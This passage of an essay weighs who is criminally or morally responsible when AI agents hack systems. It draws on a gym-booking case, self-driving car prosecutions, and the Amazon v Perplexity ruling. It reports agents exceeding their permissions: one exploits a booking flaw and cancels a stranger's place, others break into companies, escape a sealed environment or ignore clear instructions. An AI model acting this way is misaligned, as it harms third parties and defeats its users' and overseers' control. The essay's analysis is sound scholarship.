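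Johnson's second reason, given in *Computer systems* (2006), is that computers have no "intendings to act", because these arise from an agent's freedom. If intention requires a kind of freedom that no computer has, then Andrew's agent intended nothing. But that would be true even if the agent had started up by itself with no human involved, so this argument doesn't depend on whether a human instructed it.

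Fenoglio's version has the same feature. He holds that agency in the relevant sense depends on having a place in a community whose members can challenge one another, demand reasons and impose sanctions. He says that no behaviour, however sophisticated, could show that a system has such a place. This is too demanding as an account of aiming at something, though it may be a good account of what it takes to be accountable. A crow that bends a wire into a hook is trying to get food, even though no one demands reasons from it.

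Others deny that agents have aims, citing how the software works. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, argues that the language model inside an agent merely produces plausible text, with no agenda behind it. He says a junior engineer whose boss asked for an attack on a test server would never steal the answers instead, because the engineer would understand what the test was for. That is too strong, since people do cheat in tests. But if Newport is right that the model doesn't understand the purpose of the task, this counts against the second step of the argument, because a system that misunderstands what someone asked for is unlikely to be carrying out only that person's intention.

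The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Tuquero that an agent's hacking is essentially the same as a chess program beating him at chess, because "it's just a program pursuing its objectives". He meant this as a reason not to think that agents have become conscious, and it is a good one. But pursuing an objective is most of what the less demanding definitions of intention require, and anyone who accepts Russell's description accepts that the agent was pursuing one.

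### If neither the human nor the agent intended it

Andrew intended to get into a class and, by his own account, did not intend to cancel anyone's place. If only humans can have intentions, then the agent did not intend to either, so nobody intended the cancellation. The third step of the argument is then true in a sense, because the only intention was Andrew's, but he did not intend to hack anything.

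Defenders could accept this, and sometimes they would be right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it multiplied much faster than he had expected. He intended to release it but not to let it get out of hand, and the worm, which simply copied itself as its code specified, intended nothing. We can say that nobody intended the outcome without leaving out anything important.

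It leaves out more in the gym case, where the agent worked out what a flaw would allow and tried it on a particular person. Mythos 5 went further when it tried one email provider after another to publish its package. Someone who thought of these events as accidents, like a tile falling off a roof, would not have expected the agent to try another way when the first failed. Defenders who accept that nobody intended the hack still need a word for what the agent was doing. Fenoglio's word, "optimising", is reasonable, but it means much the same as "aiming" in its less demanding sense.

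The argument that agents act only on human instructions also creates a legal problem. The basic access offences require somebody to have intended the access, so if the agent cannot intend anything and its user didn't intend the access, nobody has committed the offence. People often use the argument to stop humans from blaming their software, but here it would help those humans avoid the charge.

Treating the agent's aims as the human's would avoid this result, but it would make Andrew guilty of planning a hack he had never thought of. The law sometimes makes an employer pay for what an employee did, and it can do so without attributing the employee's intentions to the employer. For example, the solicitor might have to compensate the other firm for the missing document even if she didn't mean her clerk to steal it.

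Fenoglio has a better answer, which is to blame people for something other than intent. He says that designers may not have intended or anticipated the path a system takes, and he calls delegation without adequate containment "a human design failure". Newport likewise blames the laboratories for negligence, not for wanting to attack anyone. This position is consistent and gives defenders most of what they care about, but it doesn't need the claim that agents have no aims. The couple who hired the gardener could be careless in giving him a chainsaw whether or not he meant to cut down the pear tree.

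### What survives of the argument

The argument does establish that some human decision lies behind each act of an agent. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* argues that automation can obscure the chain leading back to that decision but cannot erase it. In TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, Anna Collard of the security company KnowBe4 lists some of these decisions. Whoever deploys an agent decides what it can access, which tools it has, where it may operate and what will stop it from going further. An organisation therefore can't escape responsibility just by saying the AI acted independently.

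This may be enough to make someone answerable, meaning that other people can fairly ask them to explain their decision and perhaps to put things right. The stranger could reasonably expect this of Andrew, who had connected an agent to his accounts and asked it to move him up a waiting list. Saying that the agent thought of the cancellation by itself would be a poor answer. Samuel (1981) was still making a similar complaint when he objected to people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

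A person can be answerable in this sense without being to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, could foresee possible consequences, and was free to act otherwise. The argument from human instruction establishes the causal connection, but it doesn't show whether Andrew could have foreseen that the agent would experiment on a real customer. The programmer who released the worm also caused what followed, but philosophers debate whether he was negligent, given how little anyone then knew about worms.

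We can infer even less about intent from this argument. If an agent breaks into a system while working on someone's task, evidence that the person wanted a break-in has to come from what they wrote, knew and approved, not from the break-in alone. If OpenClaw had asked Andrew whether to cancel the booking of the person at the top of the list, and he had said yes, he would have intended the cancellation as well.

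## The comparison with self-driving cars

Many people who discuss the gym case compare the agent to a car. One reader commented under Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*, "Liability for reckless driving rests with the driver not the car manufacturer," and thought Andrew should likewise answer for his prompt. Another replied that the manufacturer is liable if a driver presses the brake and the car accelerates. The comparison can also suggest that it is silly to ask what an agent intended, since nobody would charge a car with a crime.

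People use the comparison with self-driving cars to conclude that nobody should blame the machine, that the person who started it should be held responsible, or that its manufacturer should. Each conclusion is reasonable for a different group of cars.

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, where the car at most gives warnings or brief help, to Level 5, where it can drive itself anywhere. Cruise control is Level 1. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over, as long as it stays within set limits, such as one city.

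| Type of car | Who watches the road | Who mainly answers for bad driving |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (Level 1) | The driver | The driver |
| Partial automation (Level 2) | The driver | The driver, sometimes with the manufacturer |
| Driverless taxi (Level 4) | Nobody in the car | The company behind it |

The argument that "nobody charges the car" is most convincing for cruise control, because a car that holds whatever speed the driver sets has made no choice that anyone could blame it for. A driverless taxi does choose when to brake and which lane to take, and nobody charges it because it is not a legal person and has nothing that punishment could take away.

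### Drivers who were supposed to be watching

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a dark street with her bicycle. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and take over if the system failed. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the authorities say she was streaming a television show on a phone, while her lawyers say she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

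Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the main cause, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of drivers. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly identify her or predict that she would move into its path. Uber had switched off the automatic emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to intervene.

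The other well-known prosecution concerns Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway at 74 miles an hour in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit another car, killing both people in it. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* reports that he was sentenced to two years of probation, with house arrest and community service. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) adds that a court later ordered him to pay restitution to the families. His case was probably the first in which American prosecutors brought felony charges against a driver using partial automation.

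A manufacturer can share liability even when the driver should have been watching. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

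The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and notes that the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, three state attorneys general want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

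*Benavides* was a civil case, so the jury did not find anyone guilty of a crime. But it shows that a court can hold both the user and the manufacturer responsible, whereas the two Slashdot readers assumed it had to choose between them.

### Cars that nobody has to watch

Parliament took a different approach to more advanced cars in the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, a car travels "autonomously" only if no person is controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Someone in such a car who could take control but is not doing so is the "user-in-charge", and commits no offence through the way the car drives.

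The protection ends if the car has asked the user to take over and the time to do so has run out. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or users who deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

A company called the "authorised self-driving entity", rather than the user, must keep the car safe and law-abiding. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can order the company to prevent similar breaches, compensate other road users, or pay a penalty. The company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds required information, unless it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence rises to 14 years in prison if accurate information would have revealed a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. These offences depend on what people told the government, so a prosecutor need not prove what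 the car was trying to do.

Most of this has not yet been put into practice. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027.

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" when a driverless taxi breaks a traffic rule. The notice is addressed to the manufacturer, although news reports such as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describe it as citing the car. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the department, or 24 if the officer thinks the car put someone at risk. The Washington Times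 (2026) reports that the department then investigates and can restrict or revoke the manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer can't fix the problem.

In both the British and American examples, people in a car are responsible for its driving while it is their job to watch the road. Vasquez had this job, although the Uber system was meant to drive without her. A user-in-charge doesn't have it until the car signals for help, and the Act requires the car to give enough warning for the person to get ready.

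Andrew resembles the user-in-charge in that he could not have stopped the cancellation unless the software had prompted him first, as a self-driving car prompts its user to take over. But the UK Act protects the user only after the government has approved the car and a company has accepted responsibility for it. Nobody had approved OpenClaw for booking gym classes, and no company had accepted responsibility for what it did. The comparison therefore doesn't excuse Andrew, though it doesn't show that he was negligent either.

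### Nyholm on acting under supervision

The philosopher Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that a self-driving car acts together with people and under their authority. He thinks the car has a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, because it pursues a destination, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But it doesn't choose its destination, and there is always somebody who can stop it or change its software.

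Nyholm compares a self-driving car and the people who oversee it to a child and an adult who rob a bank together. The robbery is the adult's idea, and the child carries the gun and does most of the work while the adult supervises. We hold the adult responsible. Similarly, Nyholm thinks a driver who supervises a car is responsible for it, and the manufacturer is the main party responsible for a car that its engineers monitor and update.

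This argument is stronger than the claim that agents act only on human instructions, because it is compatible with the machine forming its own aims along the way. Nyholm points out that people who choose to use a machine they know to be dangerous and unpredictable are responsible for the harm it does, so the common excuse "I couldn't have known what it would do" is not always a defence.

But the adult in his example wanted the bank robbed, whereas Andrew, by his own account, did not want anyone to lose a place. Nyholm says that when people ride in a car that its manufacturer monitors, "the traveller sets the end" and the company determines the means. He leaves open which of them is more responsible.

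Nyholm would look for the responsible person by asking who can stop the car, who is best placed to observe it, whose preferences it follows and who understands how it works. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, his critic de Jong (2019) replies that this is difficult because the answers may be different people who are not working together. In the gym case, Andrew could stop the agent, which was pursuing his goal. Anthropic had trained the model's dispositions and understood them best, but it had no part in the booking. The gym was best placed to notice a strange cancellation, but it didn't know about the agent.

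Nyholm also accepts that his account does not cover machines that people can no longer control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a borderline case, because they had escaped from their sealed environment but OpenAI could still shut them down.

### How a hack differs from a crash

A car that crashes has usually failed to reach its goal. Hitting the parked car and the people did not help McGee's Tesla get anywhere, and it would have driven on in the same way if the road had been empty. By contrast, the agents in the company break-ins entered other people's systems to get something, such as a flag or information about a scorer. Even if Andrew's agent was only testing the booking system, it used the stranger's reservation to run the test.

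We rarely ask what a self-driving car was aiming at when it crashed, because the crash served no aim. That reason doesn't apply when an AI agent's harmful act was a step towards its goal.

The offences also differ in the mental state they require. Prosecutors accused Vasquez and Aziz Riad of negligence, so they did not need to show that either had wanted to hurt anyone. The same is true of most driving offences, except in rare cases where someone uses a car as a weapon. The basic hacking offences require intent. A user who carelessly runs an agent that hacks a website may therefore have committed no hacking offence, though similar carelessness with a self-driving car would probably be a driving offence.

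Under one clause of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, officials must decide whether a car has broken a traffic rule by asking whether a human driver who did the same thing would have committed an offence. They must also assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of this imaginary driver. This works for speeding or running a red light, because people can commit those offences whatever they are thinking.

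The approach taken for self-driving cars would not work for hacking. If a human had sent the agent's request to the gym, and nobody could prove anything about that person's state of mind, there would be no offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act. Parliament could avoid the question of what a car intends because traffic offences rarely depend on intent. To treat AI agents in the same way, Parliament would have to write a new hacking offence without a mental element, or hold companies responsible for something other than the hacking itself.

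Finally, a self-driving car has one task. In the UK, its authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which it can drive itself safely and legally. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires manufacturers of ordinary-sized vehicles to test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to offer a commercial service. Regulators can compare the results with what a careful human driver would do.

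Andrew used one agent for email, restaurants and pilates, and nobody could test it on every website it might visit. Permission is also more complicated online. A car that is legal to drive may use almost any public road, so its driver seldom needs the road owner's permission. An agent moves between systems that belong to different people, each of whom can set different limits. For a car, the nearest equivalent to breaching those limits would be cutting across private land to avoid traffic.

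### A car told to hurry

The comparison works better if the car breaks the law on purpose. Suppose a passenger in a driverless taxi has 17 minutes to catch a train from a station ten miles away. The speed limit is 30 miles an hour all the way, so the journey should take 20 minutes. The passenger says "Please hurry". The car drives at 40 and arrives in 15.

Manufacturers normally program self-driving cars to obey traffic rules strictly. The hypothetical car here has instead learned from thousands of journeys what satisfies its passengers, much as a language model learns in training, and it can weigh a speed limit against other considerations.

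The car may have driven at 40 to catch the train, or because it misread a sign or its speedometer was faulty. An engineer could find out which by changing the facts, as Ward and colleagues did with GPT-4. If the car keeps to 30 when it learns that the train is running ten minutes late, it was probably speeding to catch the train. If it still drives at 40, the sign or the speedometer is a better explanation. The engineer could also check whether the car's map showed the correct limit and whether the car slowed down for speed cameras.

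Suppose the car had the correct limit on its map and was speeding to catch the train. It intended to drive at 40 and had the information that this broke the limit, but it did not aim to break it, since a limit of 40 would have suited it even better. The UK's basic hacking offence likewise requires hackers to know that they lack permission, but does not require them to want to lack it.

So the comparison with cars doesn't show that agents have no intentions. It seems to only because people think of crashes. Anyone who accepts one of the less demanding definitions of intention should say that this car sped intentionally, and that an agent can break into a website intentionally. Someone who thinks that intention requires consciousness will deny both, but because of their view about minds, not because of anything in the car example. The example also doesn't show that the car understood why speeding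 is wrong.

Under the UK Act, driving at 40 would be a breach whatever the reason, and the company would be responsible. The reason would still matter for preventing another breach. A car that misread a sign needs a better camera or map, while one that speeds to please its passengers needs different training. Engineers should also check whether the second car runs red lights when a passenger is late.

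Most people who ask a taxi driver to hurry mean "as fast as you legally can", or perhaps slightly faster. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would protect a user-in-charge who asked a self-driving car to hurry. Even where that protection doesn't apply, section 49 prevents courts from treating the car's behaviour as the user's unless the user brought it about. Saying "Please hurry" for the first time hardly seems enough. But if the user had noticed the car speeding yesterday after the same words, repeating them today would be close to asking it to speed.

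One Slashdot reader compared Andrew's request about the waiting list to pressing the accelerator until the car exceeds the speed limit. The comparison is unfair to Andrew, because pressing the accelerator directly makes a car go faster, whereas by his account he only asked whether he could move up. He was more like a passenger in a self-driving car who asks "Could we make the 9.15?" and finds that the car has tested this by speeding and has already saved two minutes. But he already knew that the agent had found a way past the gym's limit on advance bookings.

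### Tigers, dogs, genies and assistants

*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report (Tucker, 2026), quotes another comparison from Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti. Nelson imagines a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't intend what the tiger then did, but knew it could happen and is responsible for the missing lock. Nelson adds that he might not go so far as to call AI models tigers without locks.

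The tiger example shows that an owner can be to blame for harm they didn't intend, without anyone having to decide what the animal had in mind. But an owner can keep a tiger locked up, whereas an agent needs access to outside systems to book a class. OpenAI did try to contain its agents, and they broke through, so the question in that case is how strong the containment should have been. The cases also differ because a tiger attacks by nature, while the agents were working on a task someone gave them.

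A dog is a closer comparison in some ways, because people take dogs out in public and train them to do things. Like a small child, a dog can take food on purpose without being guilty of theft. In *Knoller*, the owner's guilt depended on what she had learned from her dogs' earlier behaviour. Such warnings can apply more widely with AI, because a copy of a model breaking into a system during a test is evidence about every other copy, while one dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs. The developer is more likely to have seen that evidence than a user like Andrew. The comparison fails on permission, because an AI agent, unlike a dog, can write that its owner authorised only one target.

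Schneier has long used an "AI genie" in his talks, and he presented the gym case as his hypothetical example come true. In folklore, a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have chosen. In a Slashdot reader's modern version, someone asks an AI for an excuse to miss a party, and it causes a nuclear meltdown so that the whole region must evacuate. The genie illustrates the gap between a goal and the means of reaching it better than the tiger or the dog does. But it also suggests that people could avoid trouble by wording their wishes more carefully, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored clear instructions. The genie also has no developer, so the comparison leaves out the people who could have trained the AI differently.

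The human assistant is the best comparison for intention, because she can choose between several ways of doing a job and can know that one of them is forbidden. Another Slashdot reader thought that if a person had done what Andrew's agent did, we would know who had acted in bad faith. That is probably too confident, because her messages could be read in many ways. The comparison is less useful for blame. An assistant knows what it is like to lose a place in a queue, and she can apologise sincerely to the stranger. She could also lose her job or face a charge, which would give Andrew someone else to blame.

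## When the user or deployer is to blame

No court will try Andrew's agent. Andrew's share of the blame depends on what he wanted, knew and suspected when he typed his requests. He first asked the agent for a class. By the time he asked about the waiting list, he knew the agent could get past the gym's booking limit.

### The same user before and after a warning

| Level of fault | "Book me a class" | "Can you move me up the list?" |
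|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No, he wanted a class | No, by his own account |
| Knowledge | No, booking a class doesn't normally involve exploiting a flaw | Probably not, since the agent might have said it couldn't be done |
| Recklessness | Unlikely | Possible, if he thought of the risk |
| Negligence | A weak case | A fairly strong case |

Andrew had already used the agent to book restaurants, and booking a gym class is a similar task. Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, so he may have known better than most people that agents sometimes misbehave, but that is not the same as being aware that this one would exploit a flaw in a gym's website. He could have told it to ask him before doing anything unusual, but calling him negligent for not doing so the first time would set a standard that few users meet.

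According to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026), Andrew became suspicious when the agent reported that it had booked him classes weeks further ahead than the gym would normally allow. If he was suspicious before the second request, as the order of events suggests, he had reason by then to think the agent would get round the gym's rules without asking him.

The second request was also riskier in itself. Booking a free place in a class takes nothing from anyone, but Andrew could move up a waiting list only if somebody ahead of him moved down or left. That could have happened innocently. Someone might have dropped out, or the agent could have offered to write to the gym. Still, anyone who asks this of software that has just broken a booking rule ought to wonder whether it will move him up at someone else's expense.

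Whether he was reckless depends on whether he did wonder. If he was thinking only about the class, he was at most negligent. His exact words matter too. ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that he asked whether the agent could move him up, while Axios reports that he asked it to do so. If he only asked a question, he could reasonably have expected only an answer. The agent had gone too far once before, but that was while carrying out an instruction, not by treating a question as an instruction.

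For both negligence and recklessness, the *Model Penal Code* requires a risk that is unjustifiable as well as substantial. Whether a risk is justifiable depends partly on the person's reason for taking it. A surgeon may take a large risk with a patient's life to save it. A pilates class justifies very little risk to a stranger, and Andrew could have removed most of that risk by adding a sentence telling the agent to follow the gym's rules. So he was probably negligent the second time, and he was reckless if his suspicion extended to what the agent might do next.

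Neither makes him guilty of the basic access offences, which require an intention to gain access. He can deserve some blame without having committed a crime. It would have been different if he had read that the agent had removed the person at the top of the list and then told it to remove the other two. He would then have intended the cancellations and known how the agent would make them.

A firm that deploys an agent can move up the same scale without anyone deciding to break the law. Suppose a travel company has an agent collect its competitors' prices, and the agent has been logging in to one competitor's site with a password meant for the competitor's staff. At first, the firm is taking a risk that it has failed to notice. Then an employee sees the logins in the agent's records, and the manager hears of them but asks for next week's prices as usual. The manager now knows what the agent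 will probably do and has decided to let it.

### Trying to undo the harm

Andrew told the agent to put the stranger back, and when that failed he had it report the flaw. Criminal guilt depends on a person's state of mind at the time of the act, so what someone does later can't cancel it. A thief who returns a wallet the next day has still committed theft, though a judge may give a lighter sentence.

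What a person does afterwards can be evidence of what they had in mind earlier. Andrew tried to reverse the cancellation at once, which supports his claim that he never intended it, because someone who wanted the stranger off the list would be unlikely to do that. The attempt is much weaker evidence that he wasn't reckless, since reckless people usually hope the harm won't happen and are often dismayed when it does.

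Andrew could have been more to blame if he had done nothing. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but once he noticed it, he had a duty to do what he could about it, such as calling the fire brigade. The gym case is much less serious, but the same moral point applies. If Andrew had read the agent's message and happily kept his new position, he would have been partly responsible for what the agent did.

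Andrew might have done more. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes the agent telling him, "bad news — I can't add them back", but the gym's staff could perhaps have restored the place by hand if he had phoned them. The report to the software supplier protected other customers from the same flaw but did not help the stranger. Andrew told reporters that the episode "certainly was a warning signal to use it responsibly", though the early bookings had already been one.

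### Guilt through another's act

The law has several ways to hold people responsible for crimes they get others to commit, but most of these rules are based on the assumption that whoever commits the crime is a person.

One rule concerns the innocent agent, someone who is used by another person to commit an offence but lacks the required guilt. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on a shelf. The nurse's five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the nurse's child to be involved. She had intended the death, and it came about through people who did not know what they were doing.

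This rule applies even if the AI has no mind. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy bases one of his models of AI liability on it, but a prosecutor might not need it. If an AI agent is just a tool, a person who uses it to break into a company commits the offence directly, as a burglar does with a crowbar. This is easy to argue under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, because the conduct required for the basic offence is causing a computer to perform a function, and typing an instruction to an agent does that. Under the Act, the person also need not have any particular computer or data in mind, so a user who tells an agent to break in wherever it can find credit card numbers cannot object that the agent chose the target.

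Under either approach, though, the human must have the guilty state of mind. The mother did, because she wanted the baby dead. If Andrew is telling the truth, he wanted nothing that would amount to a crime, so it makes no difference whether we call his agent a tool or an innocent agent.

While courts regard AI as incapable of guilt, they would treat even a very intelligent agent as a tool. In practice, a user therefore could not escape blame by employing an agent that understood it was doing wrong. By contrast, a human helper who understands the plan is a criminal himself rather than an innocent agent, and the person who sent him is usually an accessory to his crime.

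Accessory liability itself is a poor fit for AI. A person who helps or encourages a crime shares the guilt for it, but normally someone else must have committed the crime. If Andrew's agent can't legally be guilty of anything, there is no offence for him to have helped with. Of the routes discussed here, only this one would require the AI to be capable of committing a crime, which takes more than having a mind.

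The rule still matters when several people are involved with an agent. Suppose that one employee sets an agent on a rival company's server and a colleague supplies a stolen password for it to use. According to Just Security, American law generally requires that a helper act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, so knowing about it is not enough. Two prosecutions show the difference. Staff at Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, rewrote the advertisements to disguise what they offered and coached customers on getting past the site's own moderators. Juries could infer from this that they wanted the illegal business to succeed, and three officers were convicted at trial. (The charge was not technically one of aiding, but it required a similar intent.)

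FedEx, by contrast, shipped packages for online pharmacies that sold drugs without valid prescriptions. Prosecutors alleged that officials had warned the company several times, but it gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. The government dropped the case four days into the trial. The colleague who supplies a stolen password is closer to Backpage, while one who helps set up the agent's email account, knowing only that the agent sometimes goes too far, is closer to FedEx.

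Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe there is a high probability that the fact is true and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who strongly suspects that an agent is using stolen passwords, and therefore turns off its activity log, would meet both conditions. The AI's mind is again irrelevant, since the rule concerns only what the manager suspected and did.

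Andrew doesn't fit this description, because he read the agent's messages and reacted to them. He didn't ask in advance how it would try to move him up, but failing to ask is not a deliberate step to avoid knowing. In a hacking case, the rule can also replace only the knowledge that access is unauthorised; someone must still have intended the access.

### Acting through AI in war

Military lawyers have thought about people who act through AI for longer than most lawyers, because an autonomous weapon may choose a target that no commander chose. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) covers only international crimes, such as war crimes and genocide, but it addresses a difficulty that also arises with hacking. Intent is relatively easy to establish when someone deploys an AI system to commit a crime, but much harder to establish when the unlawful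 result was foreseeable but unwanted.

For the harder cases, he cites a suggestion that a person may be responsible if they know that the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An example is a commander who uses a system in an environment it wasn't trained for, where it will predictably fail. Australia's Criminal Code uses nearly the same words in its definition of intention, so the suggestion could apply to a user in Melbourne. It would not cover Andrew, because one early booking does not make a cancelled reservation part of the ordinary course of events. It might cover the manager of the travel company, who has seen the agent use the password and has no reason to think it will stop.

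In another of Coco's scenarios, a general knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, but he sends it into a city anyway, and it destroys a school. The general is in a much worse position than Andrew, partly because children died and partly because he had seen the system make the same mistake before. Andrew had seen his agent break a rule about dates, but he had not seen it harm another customer. An earlier incident counts more against someone the more closely it resembles the later one. International courts tend to require a high degree of fault, so a national court may convict in cases where they would not.

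### Who enters a website when an agent does

In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit had to decide who "accesses" a website when an AI agent uses it for someone. The case was between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. A user can tell the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

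Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use its store. Amazon could have blocked Comet's Assistant if it had identified itself as an AI agent, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction that barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case went on.

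The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court took this to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court held that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but that did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers.

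The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), they doubted that Congress meant to expose people to criminal charges for shopping with an AI browser. If Perplexity had been the intruder, its users might have been accessories.

The ruling is narrow. The court was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, and once it found that Perplexity probably had not accessed anything, it did not go on to decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs, and whether a company with more control over its agent might count as entering the website itself. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To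 Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The gym case has a similar technical arrangement. Anthropic's model produced the instructions, and OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own device, carried them out. An American court that followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would probably say that Andrew, not Anthropic, accessed the gym's booking system. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that a person does the accessing, and that the general difficulty is working out which person.

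But the statute also requires that the person access the computer intentionally. Amazon's customers had told the Assistant to go to Amazon and buy things, so nobody needed to ask whether they intended to access the site. Andrew meant to use the gym's system to book a class but, by his account, did not mean to enter the part that held a stranger's reservation. A hunter whose rifle goes off when he stumbles has fired the shot, but not intentionally. The ruling therefore establishes whose access it was, but not whose intention lay behind it.

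The law also has to deal with agents that don't run on the user's device. OpenAI's Dots have their own computers in the cloud, so a Dot's request to a gym would come from OpenAI's servers. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu argues that the law can't rely for long on where software runs to decide who accessed a website, because agents increasingly run on their providers' servers. He would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the law should presume that the user accessed the website and that the company behind the agent shared the user's permission. The presumption would fail if the company had used the session for its own purposes.

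This works well for shopping. Someone with an Amazon account may buy toilet paper there, and it seems to matter little whether she clicks the button or has an agent click it. It works less well when an agent goes beyond what its user asked without serving anyone else. Andrew's agent was, if anything, still on his errand rather than pursuing a project of Anthropic's, but it did something that his gym account gave him no right to do. Wu also says that the intent required by the statute must be a human's, and attributes it to the user whose errand the agent ran. That is right for a purchase the user asked for, but in the gym case it would give Andrew an intention he says he never had, when he may be better described as careless.

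The Ninth Circuit wanted to protect ordinary users from criminal charges, but it did so by holding that they, not Perplexity, access the website. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate users through its terms of service. Most users face little risk under hacking law if their accounts are valid and their agents do only what the accounts allow. A user whose agent goes further would have to argue that they did not intend it.

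### Vague requests

The strength of a defence based on lack of intent depends on why the intent was lacking. People sometimes leave the method unspecified because they have no view about it, and sometimes to avoid asking for something wrong.

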